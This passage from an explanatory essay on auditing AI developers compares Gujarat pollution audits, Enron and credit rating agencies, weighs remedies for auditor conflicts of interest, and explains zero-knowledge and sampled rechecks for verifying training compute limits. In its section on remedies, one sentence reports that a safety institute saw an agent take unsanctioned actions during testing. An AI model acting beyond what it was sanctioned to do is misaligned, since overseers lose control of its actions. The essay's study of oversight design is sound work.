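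Checks on developers would not deal with all of this danger. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to have comparable abilities during 2027, and auditing OpenAI would not restrain a criminal who runs one at home. The centre mainly advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, fix flaws within hours and replace equipment they can't maintain, none of which requires anyone to monitor AI users.

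### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Even if developers need oversight, it might matter who supplies it. Economists have tested this on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996. Each of the more polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure its emissions and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

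However, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to two years of reformed audits.

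| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | Reformed audits (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |
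| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The ordinary audits had been especially misleading about particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues.

The reform also cut the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) compared with plants under the ordinary system. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution partly because the regulator was prepared to act on them,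 and mainly at the plants that expected it to.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with reformed audits. This is strong evidence that the problem was how the audits were arranged, not a shortage of honest auditors. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they warn that the engineers who rechecked the audits might collude with auditors over time.

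Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a new scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

Audits of AI developers are harder to recheck than audits of factories. An engineer can return to a factory ten days later and measure the same chemical against the same legal limit. In Illinois, an AI developer writes much of the standard it is audited against, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether it has "substantially complied". A second team could still repeat tests of a model's abilities if the developer keeps a copy of the model.

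### Enron and the credit rating agencies

Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has also caused trouble when the auditors had well-known names to protect. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, an American energy company. In 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and it went bankrupt the following month. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

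Andersen had far more to lose than a pollution auditor in Surat, but the fear of losing it was not enough to keep its audits honest. Hardly anyone concluded that companies should stop having their accounts audited. Congress kept the audits and created a new body to inspect the auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it, and American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

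Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the organisations that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment can't explain all of those downgrades, since the collapse in house prices would have led to some even if the agency had been honest. A study cited by Duflo and colleagues gives better evidence. It compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

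The ratings also show how a bad check can be worse than none. Financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so an inflated rating left a bank with less protection. AI audits could do similar damage if officials relaxed after reading a clean report, or if the report protected a developer from lawsuits, as the first version of California's SB 813 would have allowed.

The need for oversight doesn't depend on who supplies it, but its quality does. In the invented example, the audit was worth $1.5 million because the outsider caught half of the dangers that the developer missed or hid. An auditor afraid of losing the client might report only a tenth of them. The danger and the developer's blind spots would be the same, but the audit would be worth $300,000. If officials trusted the report and stopped looking, the audit could do more harm than good.

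Critics who distrust oversight vendors are right to ask who chooses and pays them. That is a good argument for changing how vendors are chosen and paid. It is an argument against oversight itself only if no affordable arrangement would make the oversight trustworthy enough to be useful.

### Remedies and what they cost

Governments could do the evaluations themselves. AISI doesn't need OpenAI's business, and it reported its router mistake along with its results. But taxpayers have to pay, and a public body has to compete with very rich companies for the same experts. Public evaluators also make consequential mistakes. AISI has reported that an agent took unsanctioned actions while the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5.

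A government can have conflicts of interest too. It may want a developer to build data centres in the country, or to punish one that refuses to work with its armed forces. The US government's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. New York's RAISE Act puts its new oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and requires the office to publish yearly reports, which would at least let outsiders notice if the office treated one company more leniently than another.

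Paying private auditors from a common fund can stop them from depending on a particular client. It can also address part of David Sacks's complaint that regulation favours the largest companies. Suppose four developers each earn $50 billion a year, a fifth earns $500 million, and each audit costs $5 million. If they split the $25 million total in proportion to revenue, the smallest pays about $62,000 instead of $5 million, and the others pay about $6.2 million each.

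Somebody still has to set the auditors' fees. If the fees are too low, auditors will cut corners, as they did in Gujarat, but fees that are too high will give them a strong reason to lobby for more audits.

Random assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. It works less well when only a few organisations are competent, because the one assigned may already work inside the developer or know nothing about biological weapons. Each new auditor also has to learn a complicated company from the beginning, and more people learn its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for complex businesses. The Illinois law requires neither random assignment nor a common fund.

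Open standards would let anyone see what an auditor had checked and how strict the pass mark was. They would also help new auditors compete with established ones. But a developer can train its model to pass a test it has seen in advance, and some tests of dangerous knowledge would be dangerous to publish. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and the pass mark but keep the questions secret.

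Legislators can also give a check an expiry date so that it doesn't outlast its purpose, although the history of the NSA's phone records collection shows that the date achieves little if voters don't know what legislators are renewing. A law could require an independent public report before each renewal, listing what the check had found and what it had cost. This would work better for incident reporting, which produces evidence every year, than for protection against very rare disasters, where a check that works looks the same as one that wastes money. A useful check could also lapse because Congress is busy with something else.

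Limits on use would do more to protect individuals. A law could forbid auditors from sharing users' conversations, restrict who may search the audit records and require auditors to delete personal data after a set time. The drawback is that an auditor who came across evidence of an unrelated crime would usually have to ignore it. Most people would want an exception for an imminent threat to someone's life, but legislators would have to define it narrowly, because vague exceptions make function creep easy.

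### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

It is safer still if the checker never receives the sensitive information. A website that sells alcohol has to confirm that a customer is over 18, but it doesn't need their name or date of birth. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2025 Google began adding such proofs to its Wallet app, so that people could confirm their age to a website without showing an identity document.

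In principle, the same method could show that a developer had obeyed a limit on training, such as the 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft treaty. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 20 billion × 5 trillion = 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is within the limit. The developer wants to prove this but doesn't want rivals to learn the size of the model or what data it used. The proof would work like this:

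1. The developer publishes "fingerprints" of its training code, its data and the model at regular stages. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the file, and changing the file would change the fingerprint.
2. After training, the developer's computers produce a proof of a single statement: starting from random numbers, this code and this data produced this model in no more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
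3. An inspector runs a quick calculation that compares the proof with the fingerprints. If the statement is false, the proof will almost certainly fail.

The inspector learns that the run stayed under the limit but not that it used 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and learns nothing about the text or the model's design.

The proof covers only the run that the developer declared. Suppose the developer owns 10,000 H100 chips. At the speed that MIRI assumes, the declared run would occupy them for about 17 hours. The chips could perform 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a 30-day month, so the proof would account for about 2% of their capacity. The developer could have used the rest to train a much larger model in secret. Cryptography can make an inspection less intrusive, but it can't find a hidden data centre, so inspectors would still need a register of chips and some account of what the chips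 did for the rest of the month.

The other obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than the work it describes. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 10 million parameters. The model in the example is 2,000 times larger, and its training could take hundreds of thousands of steps.

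A method that takes less computing resembles the rechecks in Gujarat. The developer divides its record of the run into, say, 1,000 segments and publishes their fingerprints. The inspector picks 50 at random, and a sealed computer that both sides trust repeats them and shows only whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 50 of the 1,000 segments, the inspector would have about a 93% chance of catching at least one. The check would take about 5% as much computing as the original run. It is hard to build a computer that both sides trust, and to allow for the tiny differences that appear when different chips repeat the same calculation.

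| Method | What the checker learns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge age check | The person is old enough | In use |
| Nvidia's tracking software | Which country a chip is in | In use |
| Timed location check | The greatest distance at which a chip could be | Demonstrated on H100 chips |
| Repeating parts of a training run in a sealed computer | Whether the sample matches the developer's record | Research |
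| Zero-knowledge proof of a leading model's whole training run | Whether one statement about the run is true | Research, with demonstrations on small networks |

The audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 won't depend on any of the methods that are still research.
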